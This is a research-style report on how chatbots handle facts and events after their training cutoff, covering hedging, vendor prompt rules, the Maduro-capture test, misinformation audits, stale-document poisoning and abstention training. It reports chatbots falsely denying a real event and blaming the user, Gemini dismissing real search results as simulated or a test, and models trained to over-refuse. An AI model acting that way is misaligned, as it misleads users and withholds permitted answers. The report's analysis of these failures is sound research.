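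The Opus 4 prompt was the first in this series with a specific instruction about elected officials, which was to give a dated answer with a warning. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.7 three times in one paragraph to point users to web search. It also told the model to say when it wasn't "absolutely certain" that what it recalled was true and relevant, so a model that followed the prompt strictly would add a caveat to almost everything.

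By September 2026, Anthropic had shortened this to "not certain" in the prompt for Fable 5.1. It also separated facts the model can't verify, which it may give with a warning, from facts it has no real basis for, where it should say it doesn't know. This distinction is useful because Berg's name belongs in the first group and the result of the March election in the second. But the prompt still requires the model to add a warning "wherever its knowledge could be superseded", and nearly any fact about people or institutions could be. Instructions to mention its cutoff only when relevant and to keep caveats brief reduce this problem.

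Claude may get other instructions about current events besides these passages. According to Claude's output to Willison, Anthropic adds further blocks to the prompt for tools such as web search. Willison concluded that important parts of the prompt are still unpublished.

OpenAI gives more general instructions in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec. It lists outdated information as one of five causes of uncertainty. It prefers ordinary phrases, such as "If my information is up to date", to percentages unless the user or developer asks for numbers. It also includes an example of a dated answer, in which the model gives the San Francisco Giants' roster "as of August 2023".

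Another of OpenAI's examples is about the population of Paraguay. In the approved reply, the model searches the web and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 for 8 January 2025. OpenAI rejects a reply that cites the 2022 census and puts the population "currently" at 6,109,644, because that information is probably out of date. But the two figures differ by 14%, far more than a population normally grows in two or three years, so most of the difference must come from the sources. One is a census and the other is an estimate based on United Nations data. The mistake in the rejected reply is the word "currently". Even without a search, "The 2022 census counted 6,109,644 people" would have been a good dated answer.

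OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec, in August 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how models should respond to false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI describes the Model Spec partly as a target, so its examples are weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves.

Google's advice for its Gemini 3 Flash model focuses on dates. Templates copied by Tabbit, a third-party website, include instructions that the model's knowledge cutoff is January 2025 and that it must use the current date when writing search queries. Another line gives the year as 2026, but in a copy on Qiita, a Japanese site for programmers, the same line says 2025. Developers who paste in the template and don't update it will give their model the wrong year from the next 1 January, so Tabbit recommends having the software fill in the year.

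Gemini can work out the gap from the two dates, but these two instructions don't cover how to word an answer if it can't search. Google's *Prompt design strategies* advises developers to avoid relying on models for factual information. This advice is safe, but few chatbot users follow it.

Anthropic's instructions are the most useful of these for the question about the prime minister. Under them, the model should give the name, a warning and a place to check. OpenAI has a better rule for deciding whether a warning is needed. Under that rule, the model should express uncertainty when the uncertainty would or should affect what the user does.

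### How people react to hedges

A hedge helps only if it changes how much people rely on an answer. Ideally, they rely less on wrong answers but still accept right ones. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of whom saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they relied less on wrong answers, though some people still accepted them.

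Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. They are also less accurate for events after the cutoff. In December 2027, millions of people know who the prime minister is, but the model doesn't have that information, so "I don't know whether she's still in office" is better than "It's unclear whether she's still in office".

That study doesn't show that dates work as well as hedges. "In June 2026 it was Anna Berg" expresses no doubt, and a hurried reader may notice only the name. The first-person result suggests adding "I don't know whether that has changed", at least when a mistake would have serious consequences. A cheap experiment could compare the two versions on outdated facts and help show how many readers ignore the date.

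Leaving out the hedge also affects readers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that people relied heavily on models' answers even when the wording didn't express certainty. So a plain answer such as "Anna Berg" seems to be enough for users to rely on, and they may not remember that the model has a training cutoff.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match each model's internal confidence, people's confidence became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

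This is good evidence that wording can work. But when an answer may be outdated, the wording should match the chance that the answer is still true, not the model's internal confidence.

#### Numbers or words

OpenAI's preference for words over percentages makes conversation more natural, but people interpret the same words very differently. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) studied this in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses fixed phrases for probabilities, such as "very likely" for at least 90%. Ordinary readers across 24 countries took these phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the text also gave the numbers.

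Expressing uncertainty in numbers doesn't seem to reduce trust much. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Telling people about uncertainty reduced their trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words instead of as a numerical range.

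Neither study involved a chatbot, and people may react differently to a percentage from a machine. But the studies suggest that "probably" is a poor way to express a precise probability. For Berg's 45%, "about even odds" is a good compromise, since it sounds natural and most people know roughly what it means. "I think it's still Anna Berg" would be wrong, because it suggests a chance above 50%.

### Whether hedges match the model's confidence

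Even a well-worded hedge is useless if the model adds it at random. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measured this in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* For each claim in a reply, they compared two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the model's confidence, which they estimated by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the answers agreed. The other is decisiveness, or how sure the wording would make a reader. For a reply with a single claim, the score is

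faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

If a model gives the same name half the time but states it without hedging, its confidence is 0.5, its decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness is 0.5. Adding "it may be" before the name would lower its decisiveness to about 0.5 and raise its faithfulness to about 1. Hedging an answer that the model always gives can also lower its faithfulness.

The models usually answered decisively however much their answers varied, and when they did hedge, the hedges had little to do with their confidence. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of models and prompts. Simply asking for honest hedges helped only a little, but prompts based on how people reflect on their own thinking improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

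For outdated answers, though, a high faithfulness score can be misleading. Suppose a model names Berg 95 times out of 100. If it states her name without hedging, its faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.95| = 0.95. If it correctly tells the user that there is a 45% chance she is still in office, and a grader treats this as a hedge on the same claim, the score drops to 1 − |0.45 − 0.95| = 0.50. The honest answer scores lower because the measure doesn't account for time.

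A dated answer avoids this problem. "In June 2026 the prime minister was Anna Berg" is a claim about the past, and the model can justifiably be 95% confident in it. The model can state this part firmly and express uncertainty only about what has happened since. A developer who trains a model to match its wording to its confidence should score the two parts separately.

### When a caveat is worth adding

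A model shouldn't attach a hedge to every answer. Hedges take time to read, and people soon learn to skip them. If every answer has one, readers also can't use hedges to tell which answers are uncertain.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and 10 of the answers are outdated. If it adds "this may be out of date" to all 100, the user learns only that each answer has a 10% chance of being outdated. Now suppose it adds the warning to just 20 answers, including 8 of the 10 outdated ones. An answer with a warning has a 40% chance of being outdated, and one without has a 2.5% chance. The user knows which answers to check and has 80 fewer warnings to read.

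A general notice can cover the rest. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* explains that the models have a knowledge cutoff, that a confident answer may still be wrong, and that users should check important information. Repeating this in every reply would add nothing for someone who has read the page. Most users probably haven't read it, but they will soon stop reading a warning that appears under every answer.

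In March 2026, OpenAI cited user feedback when it updated GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, partly to reduce unnecessary caveats. Such feedback is a better guide to what annoys people than to which warnings they need. A user may benefit from a warning about the March election even if they dislike it. Zhou and colleagues found that people who rated answers for use in training were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

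OpenAI advises models to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, influence what the user does, and to take into account both the degree of uncertainty and the harm a wrong answer could do. This can be written as a simple formula. Let p be the chance that the answer has changed, L the user's loss from acting on the old answer, c the cost of checking and r the cost of reading the caveat. If a caveat would lead the user to check and so avoid the loss, it is worth adding when

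pL > c + r

Suppose a user needs the prime minister's name for an invitation, and reprinting the invitations would take an hour. With no election since the cutoff, there is a 31% chance that the name has changed, so the expected loss from answering without a caveat is about 19 minutes. Reading a caveat that the name may have changed takes a few seconds and checking the name takes a minute, so the model should add the caveat. If the user is only curious, and a mistake would waste half a minute at most, the caveat isn't worth adding. For the chemical symbol for gold, the chance of a change is practically zero, so no loss is large enough to justify a caveat.

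The formula applies to extra sentences about training data, possible changes and web search, but not to the date itself. Even a user who is only curious should get the date, because "In June 2026 it was Anna Berg" is only a few words longer than "It's Anna Berg", and without those words the model would be presenting old information as current.

A caveat can also become unnecessary during a conversation. If the model has already told the user that its information ends in June 2026, and the user then asks about five more prime ministers, the model can name them without repeating the date. It should add a warning only where it has a specific reason to expect a change, such as a scheduled election or an announced resignation.

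## Answering when a user or document reports an unseen event

At around 2 a.m. local time on 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump announced the capture on social media a few hours later. A little before 9 a.m. in New York that morning, WIRED asked the free versions of four AI services why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It reported the results in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*.

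Google's Gemini 3 confirmed the attack, gave both governments' accounts of the reasons and cited 15 sources. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first replied that it had no information about an invasion and added, "This hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025." Then it searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarized the morning's events.

ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" without searching, and listed things the US had supposedly not done, including capturing Maduro. It suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media had confused the user. Perplexity, a search service built on AI models, replied that no credible reporting supported the question. It also blamed misinformation and said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

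ChatGPT and Perplexity both falsely denied the event and told a well-informed user that they had fallen for a falsehood. Claude's first reply was literally true, but "this hasn't happened" sounds like a denial, and the reply is irrelevant because its date is a year before the event. Saying "I have no record of this, but my training data ends in January 2025" gives the same information without contradicting anyone.

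### Why ChatGPT didn't search

WIRED called the errors "expected behavior". It reported that the free version of ChatGPT used a model with a cutoff of 30 September 2024, so the model couldn't have learned about the attack in training.

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism rejects this explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, two days after the attack, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The centre therefore blames "inconsistent decisions about when to activate Web search tools" and considers the failure a product defect.

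The Tow Center is right that the cutoff can't be the whole explanation. Gemini and Claude also had old training data, but they got the answer by searching. Reports disagree about the exact cutoff dates. For example, WIRED gives January 2025 for Gemini 3, while *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, from Digital Watch, says its training data ended in 2024. But all the cutoffs in these reports are at least four months before the attack, so every model needed to search to answer.

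It is less clear why ChatGPT skipped the search that morning. Commenters on Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reported getting up-to-date answers from ChatGPT the same afternoon. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports that the error was gone a couple of hours after WIRED's question, and he suspects that OpenAI had patched it. The system that decides when to search may also be somewhat random, or it may have reacted to the growing number of news stories. Asking the question a hundred times that morning, each time in a new conversation, would have helped tell these explanations apart. Random decisions would have produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, while a patch would have produced a sudden switch to right ones.

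Services don't search every time because searching uses computing power and makes the user wait. According to CJR, an automated routing system decides from signals in the question and its context, and the companies don't disclose how this works. A Perplexity spokesperson did tell WIRED, though, that the service had classified the question as "likely fraud" and passed it to a "lower-tier model". If the surprising content triggered that label, the routing did the opposite of what was needed, because surprising claims about current events most need a search.

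A better rule would be to search whenever a question presupposes an important event that the model has no record of. The model then only has to detect the missing record, not assess whether the event is plausible. If the claim turns out to be a joke, the search has wasted a few seconds.

### Disbelief that survives the evidence

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model had no internet access at first. According to Digital Watch, it wouldn't accept that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, but these didn't convince it. Once it had access to live information, the model accepted the date and apologized.

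Search doesn't always remove the doubt, though. In February 2026, a user published excerpts from the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro writes before it answers. The prompt gave the date, and the search tool returned current pages. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but only after considering whether the pages came from satire or an alternate reality. With other questions, it described search results as simulated, treated 2026 as a fictional setting or concluded that it was probably being tested. The user found the final answers nearly always reasonable, so the main problem was wasted time.

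Users had noticed similar behaviour in an earlier model. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user reports that the model gave the right date in Google's consumer app but kept giving the year as 2024 in AI Studio, a site for developers. In another thread, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reports that Gemini, working in a coding tool, offered to add references to their website. The links didn't work, and the model's explanation was that it had treated 2026 as the future. The consumer app found current links for the same user.

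These are individual reports, and they show what the models did but not why. A reply in the Gemini 2.5 thread attributes the behavior to missing tools, since the consumer app can search for the date. That fits Karpathy's experience but not the reasoning from February 2026, when the model had both the date and search results. Two other explanations are guesses. Some users wonder whether Google's efforts to protect Gemini from malicious instructions hidden in web pages have made it less likely to accept surprising information in general. The model may also have seen so many artificial tasks in training that it treats anything odd as a test.

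Whatever the cause, a model reasons poorly when it dismisses web pages as fake or as a test because they are dated after its cutoff. People use a model almost entirely after its cutoff, so it should expect to see such pages. Even if it is being tested, it can safely treat them as real, because someone who gives it pages from 2026 presumably wants to see how it answers in 2026.

### How much a question proves

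Suppose a model with no search tool gets WIRED's question. Based on its training data, it estimates a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) that the US has captured Maduro since the cutoff.

The question is evidence too, because people ask why something happened far more often when it did happen. Suppose that after a real capture, 5% of all questions about Venezuela would mention it. Without one, rumours, fiction and people testing the chatbot might still account for 0.1%. The question is then 50 times likelier if the capture is real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is to multiply the odds by this factor:

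new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the event is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

The new odds are 50 to 99, which is a probability of 50/149, or about 34%.

If there is a 34% chance that the event happened, the model shouldn't accept or deny it. A denial has a 66% chance of being right, which is too low if a wrong answer loses three points but high enough if it loses only one. But a false denial is worse than an ordinary mistake because it can persuade users to distrust accurate news.

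In the best reply, the model says that it has no record of Maduro being captured, that its training data ends too early to include such an event, and that any major news site will have the answer. This fits Anthropic's instruction to neither confirm nor deny such claims. The model can add what it knows, for example that the US had accused Maduro of drug trafficking for years.

The probability changes quickly when the model can search. Suppose it finds reports from three outlets that work independently, and each report is ten times more likely if the capture is real than if it isn't. Together, the reports multiply the odds that the capture is real by 1,000.

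| Evidence so far | Odds | Chance that the event is real |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| The user's question | 50 to 99 | 34% |
| One independent report | 500 to 99 | 83% |
| Two independent reports | 5,000 to 99 | 98% |
| Three independent reports | 50,000 to 99 | 99.8% |

A factor of ten is very cautious for a major news agency, which would hardly ever report a president's capture by mistake. But some claims start from a much lower probability. If the model had given the event a chance of 1 in 10,000, the question would raise it only to 0.5%, and all three reports together would raise it to 83%. Enough good reports can therefore establish nearly any claim, though less likely claims need more evidence.

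An empty search can also be informative, unlike the lack of a record in the training data. Suppose that by 9 a.m. a search would find reports of a real capture 95% of the time. If it finds none, the odds fall to a twentieth of what they were, and the probability drops from 34% to about 2.5%. The model can then reasonably reply that the event doesn't seem to have happened. But if the event reportedly happened ten minutes ago, a search might miss it half the time, and an empty result lowers the probability only to 20%. Small local events may never appear in the results.

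### What makes reports weaker

The calculation with three reports works only if the reports are independent. If two of the outlets copied the third, the three reports together multiply the odds by 10 instead of 1,000, and the probability is 83%.

Someone may also have planted the story. Lawfare describes state-backed propaganda outlets that increasingly imitate legitimate media, and a chatbot could easily mistake several of these sites for independent confirmation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone would plant the story on dozens of websites if the event hadn't happened. Finding dozens of reports is then at most five times likelier if the event is real. This raises the probability that it happened from 34% to at most 72%, however many sites carry the story. To be more confident, the model needs a source that propagandists can't easily imitate, such as a news agency's own website.

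Gemini's disbelief might work in the same way. If a model thinks there is a 50% chance that its search results are simulated, and that a simulation would show reports of the event whether or not it happened, even a thousand articles can't do much more than double the odds that it did. Karpathy's screenshots were weak evidence because users can edit or invent anything they paste into a conversation. A pasted article is therefore weaker evidence than one the model finds itself, but it still counts, since most people who paste an article haven't forged it.

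Fake evidence can accompany real events. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that images of Maduro under armed guard were forgeries, although the White House had confirmed the operation. A model that recognizes such a picture as fake should ignore it and judge the event by the other reports, rather than conclude that the event is fake too.

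### Accepting events that never happened

A model trained to believe whatever users tell it would avoid false denials, but it would also repeat any hoax they passed on. Web search doesn't solve this problem. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* summarizes two audits by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. In August 2024, chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions. A year later, when they could search the web, they declined none, and 35% of their answers were wrong. Many of the earlier refusals had presumably protected users from false answers, though they also withheld true ones.

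The result was more encouraging in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), where six chatbots with web access debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. With NewsGuard, the American broadcaster chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question (did this happen?) and a leading one (why did this happen?). They put all 30 questions to the chatbots in July 2026.

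That leaves roughly 45 failures in 180 answers, but the standard was strict. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion.

One of the leading questions was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled the monastery in June and then blamed Ukraine, and all six chatbots pointed out the mistake. Like WIRED's question about Maduro, this one was about why a country had carried out an attack, and the event was too recent for the model's training data. But the premise about Venezuela was true, and ChatGPT was wrong to reject it. A model can't determine from a question's wording whether its premise is true, so it has to look at the reports.

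Chatbots sometimes relied on false reports. When the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine, so a single forgery looked like a respected source confirmed by others. Meta AI mentioned that it couldn't find official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped after the first would believe the story. NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed than in those that debunked the story.

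NPR compared chatbots with search engines, counting only complete failures to challenge a story. The chatbots failed less often than the first page of search results, and the AI summaries above those results failed most often.

Google objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use, which is a fair point about the failure rate. A more serious limitation is that all 15 stories were false. A chatbot that denied every surprising event would have scored perfectly, but it would have failed WIRED's question. A test needs both real and invented events to show whether a model can tell them apart.

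Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors by chatbots over five months, many of them about pictures and videos. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT, said that a real video of a London march in September 2025 showed a different march in May 2026, which the user had asked about. After Full Fact published its article, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same mistake about the march and Grok still treated the picture from Iran as real, so publishing a correction doesn't always stop models from repeating an error.

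Grok made both kinds of error about Zohran Mamdani. It accepted an invented quotation attributed to him and later denied that he was mayor of New York. Full Fact asked about false claims that were already circulating, so its count doesn't show how often chatbots fail on ordinary questions. But the Grok example suggests that a model that accepts false reports can also deny true ones.

### Trusting outdated pages

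A page can also mislead a model without anyone having lied, like the page from February 2027 that names Anna Berg as prime minister.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often outdated documents lead models to change right answers to wrong ones. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platform policies where official guidance had been reversed. They first asked each model the question without a document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with a short document that gave the old guidance.

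When the prompt included only the year and the old recommendation, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and a Qwen model changed 37%. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the researchers also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. A single outdated document also overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct answers about medicine.

A developer might well instruct a model to trust documents over its memory, to prevent false denials. That instruction would have helped ChatGPT if it had searched on 3 January and found reports of the attack, but it does harm when the document is outdated. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so the difficulty is in knowing when to follow a document.

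Comparing dates is an obvious remedy, and OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-5.2 asks the model to do this with news. But in another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept a document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, and this had little effect on the answers. The guidance in the document still applied on one date and had been replaced by the other. Once the researchers stated when the guidance had stopped applying, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

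Few pages indicate when they will stop being true. The reporter who wrote about Berg in February 2027 couldn't have known that Jonas Lind would replace her in April. A model has to find that limit elsewhere, such as in a newer page, which would already give it the answer. Explicit limits are more useful for laws, medical guidelines and software manuals, because their publishers often record which version replaced which.

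Ranking newer documents higher also helps a little. In sets of one current and two outdated documents, the ranking reduced the share of answers that turned wrong by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could rank outdated documents first.

The documents in these experiments were much shorter than most web pages, and some were a single line, so the rates may be different for real searches. But Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found related errors in ordinary chatbot answers. Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and the chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current or missed a change in policy. Either outdated web pages or outdated training data could have caused these errors.

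A model can at least compare a page's date with its own effective cutoff for the subject. If the page is newer, the model's training data is not evidence against it. If the page is older, the model may have learned about a later change, so it should be slower to give up its own answer. For example, a model with a June 2026 cutoff should accept a reliable report of Lind's appointment in April 2027, but it should be wary of a 2019 medical guideline that contradicts its training data from 2025.

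### Supplying the event in advance

A developer who knows that users will ask about a particular event that happened after the training cutoff can describe it in the system prompt. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 5 in the notice about the suspension of two Anthropic models. Without that notice, Claude could easily have taken the story for a rumour, since companies seldom withdraw a new product three days after releasing it.

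In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended them on 12 June because of export controls. The US Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The passage links to the company's statement. If Claude can search, it should check for newer information; otherwise, it should suggest Anthropic's website.

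The end date is particularly useful given what Ahmed and colleagues found about explicit limits. A notice written on 13 June that mentioned only the suspension would have been outdated in less than three weeks, and Claude might have kept telling users that the models were unavailable.

This approach can cover only a few events, because somebody has to choose each one, write it up and keep it current. It wouldn't have helped in the first hours after an attack that almost nobody expected. Anthropic also didn't date the passage. A date would let a model without search work out how long the situation has had to change.

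## Training models to abstain on time-dependent questions

To train a model to abstain, a developer collects example questions, decides on the right response to each, and chooses a training method that makes those responses more likely. For questions about recent events, the right response is hard to decide because it depends on when the model's training text ends.

### Which examples to collect

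Questions whose answers changed after the cutoff are the obvious place to start. A developer has some of these even before release. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 about two months after its cutoff, and many ministers, coaches and prices change in two months. The developer has many more for a model whose cutoff is years in the past.

A training set containing only questions whose answers have changed would teach the model that every office-holder it remembers has left, and it might refuse to name a prime minister a week after its cutoff. The set should therefore include offices that didn't change hands, in realistic proportions. If offices change hands every four years on average and the questions are asked eighteen months after the cutoff, the set should have about 69 unchanged offices for every 31 changed ones. It also needs permanent facts, such as the chemical symbol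 for gold, so that the model learns when to leave out the caveat that its answer may be out of date.

Real events soon end up in the training text of newer models. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by inventing events for the years 2030 to 2035, including a football World Cup, a British general election and a typhoon. Building the collection took about 350 hours, partly because people had to check that the details were consistent. The researchers mainly wanted to teach models new facts, but they also wrote questions that a model should decline to answer.

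### Labels that expire

Suppose a developer trains a model with a June 2026 cutoff to answer "Who won the March 2027 election?" with "I don't know", which is the correct label for that model. The developer then reuses the example to train a successor with a June 2027 cutoff. The successor's training text contains hundreds of reports of the result, so the example now trains it to say "I don't know" when it could give the right answer.

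If the old set had 1,000 such questions about events spread evenly over the year after June 2026, all 1,000 labels would be wrong for the successor. With a cutoff of December 2026, about half would be wrong. The wrong labels could also affect how the model answers other questions. A model can learn to decline when it lacks knowledge only if its training examples consistently link declining to lacking knowledge. Wrong labels weaken that link, and the model may instead learn a cruder rule, such as declining every question about elections.

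A better approach is to store the dates between which each answer was true and generate the label from those dates and the model's training cutoff.

| Question asked in December 2027 | Label for a June 2026 cutoff | Label for a June 2027 cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Who won the March 2027 election? | "My training data ends before that election." | The opposition |
| Who is prime minister? | "In June 2026 it was Anna Berg, but an election was due in March 2027." | "In June 2027 it was Jonas Lind." |
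| Who was prime minister in May 2026? | Anna Berg | Anna Berg |
| What is the chemical symbol for gold? | Au | Au |

The developer should also check whether the model can correctly answer questions about events in the last few months before its stated cutoff, since its effective cutoff may be earlier.

Zheng and colleagues use two labels for abstention. Their stated cutoff is December 2035. If a question is about an unfamiliar event from 2030 to 2035, the model should reply that it has no record of it. If the event is from 2036 or later, the model should reply that the date is after its cutoff. The distinction is useful because the missing record is evidence against the event only in the first case.

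The current date in the examples should vary too. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models pick up the year from their example conversations, so a set written entirely in 2026 could teach a model that it is always 2026.

### Imitation and rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model a question with a target response and adjusts the weights to make that response more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

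*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin et al., 2026) compares these methods on TimeQA, a set of more than 20,000 questions about facts that change over time. Each question comes with a long document, and sometimes the right response is "No Answer". For example, Anna Karina had no husband from 1966 to 1967, but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre when asked who was married to her in those years.

The model was trained to imitate a few thousand worked solutions from OpenAI's o1 before reinforcement learning, which failed without this step. During reinforcement learning, a correct "No Answer" earned 1 point. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, with 1 for matching the reference answer exactly and up to 1 for the words it shared with that answer. Abstaining when the question was answerable earned nothing, as did answering an unanswerable question.

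The table shows how often responses exactly matched the reference when the models had the document.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no extra training | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, worked solutions and reinforcement learning | 43.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| o4-mini | 44.1% | 37.1% |

A tiny model impressively outscored GPT-4o, but the score for supervised fine-tuning is suspiciously low. A program that always wrote "No Answer" would probably have scored about 12% on the easy questions, because about 12% of them had no answer. After fine-tuning, the model's answers shared more words with the reference answers, so it may have learned to give roughly the right answers in the wrong form. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against supervised fine-tuning in general.

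Reinforcement learning made the model better at recognizing unanswerable questions in the easy set, but in the hard set it made the model abstain less and answer more of the questions it should have declined. The scoring may be part of the reason. Let q be the chance that the model's answer is exactly right and u the chance that the question has no answer. Ignoring credit for partial matches, the model earns an average of 2q points for answering and u points for abstaining. If q = 0.4 and u = 0.6, it averages 0.8 points for answering and 0.6 for abstaining, so it scores higher on average by answering even though its answer will probably be wrong.

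The share of unanswerable questions in the training data also affects how often the model abstains. At 12.4%, the model rarely abstained. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, it abstained every time. The same scoring helps explain this. If a model can answer 30% of the answerable questions correctly, then with 12.4% unanswerable questions, always answering earns about 0.53 points per question and always abstaining earns 0.12. With 50%, always answering earns 0.30 and always abstaining earns 0.50.

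The biggest limitation for the prime minister question is that "No Answer" in TimeQA means the supplied document doesn't support an answer, which a model can discover by reading carefully. In December 2027 the model has no document to read, and its memory contains a plausible name, so it could do very well on TimeQA and still name Anna Berg without a caveat.

### How refusals spread to other questions

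If every training example ends in "I don't know", a model can fit the data perfectly by always writing "I don't know", without learning which questions call for that answer. Adding answerable questions helps, but may not be enough.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, trained models on about 23,000 unanswerable problems and 57,000 answerable ones, all with written reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on maths. They compared these models with ones trained by their own method, which doesn't train on refusals. When the prompt explicitly allowed abstention, the 14-billion-parameter model with refusal training got 68.1% of answerable questions right, and the other model got 84.0%. When the prompt didn't explicitly allow it, the figures were 76.7% and 85.2%.

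The refusal-trained model was worse at answering questions but still had the higher F1 score for abstention, which combines the share of abstentions that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions the model declined. A developer who compared the models only on that score would have picked the refusal-trained one.

### Pairs of good and bad responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) lets a developer penalize needless abstention explicitly. Each training example has a preferred response and a rejected one. For each response, let r be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

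−log σ(β(log r₁ − log r₂))

where r₁ is for the preferred response, r₂ is for the rejected one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the value Zheng and colleagues used, the loss falls to about 0.22 once the preferred response is 1,000 times likelier than before and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely.

Their pairs follow this pattern:

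| Subject of the question | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| An event the model has learned about | The right answer, usually with reasoning | An outdated answer, an invented one or a needless abstention |
| An unknown event dated 2030 to 2035 | No record of such an event | A confident invention |
| An event dated 2036 or later | The date is after the cutoff | A confident invention |
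| A tiny detail of a known event, such as the temperature that day | What the model knows, and that this detail is missing | A confident invention |

The first row protects against over-abstention. A reply that cites the knowledge cutoff is right for an event in 2036 but is a rejected response if the model has learned about the event.

This approach seems to tolerate a large share of abstention examples. When Zheng and colleagues raised the share from 10% to 50% with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on answerable questions fell by 6.2%, while abstention on unanswerable ones rose by nearly 53%. By contrast, the TimeQA model stopped answering altogether at 50%.

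The final results were mixed. After adding 542 facts, the researchers gave three models 258 new questions that they should decline. Training raised the abstention rate from 81.0% to 83.3% for Llama and from 66.7% to 74.8% for Gemma 3 4B, but lowered it from 77.1% to 65.9% for Olmo 3 7B. The three models answered 65% to 79% of the answerable questions correctly.

The order of training also mattered. Llama declined only 2.9% of unanswerable questions when the researchers switched between their own pairs and general-purpose pairs at every step, but 82.9% when they switched every 100 steps. They suspect that switching at every step dilutes the abstention examples too much.

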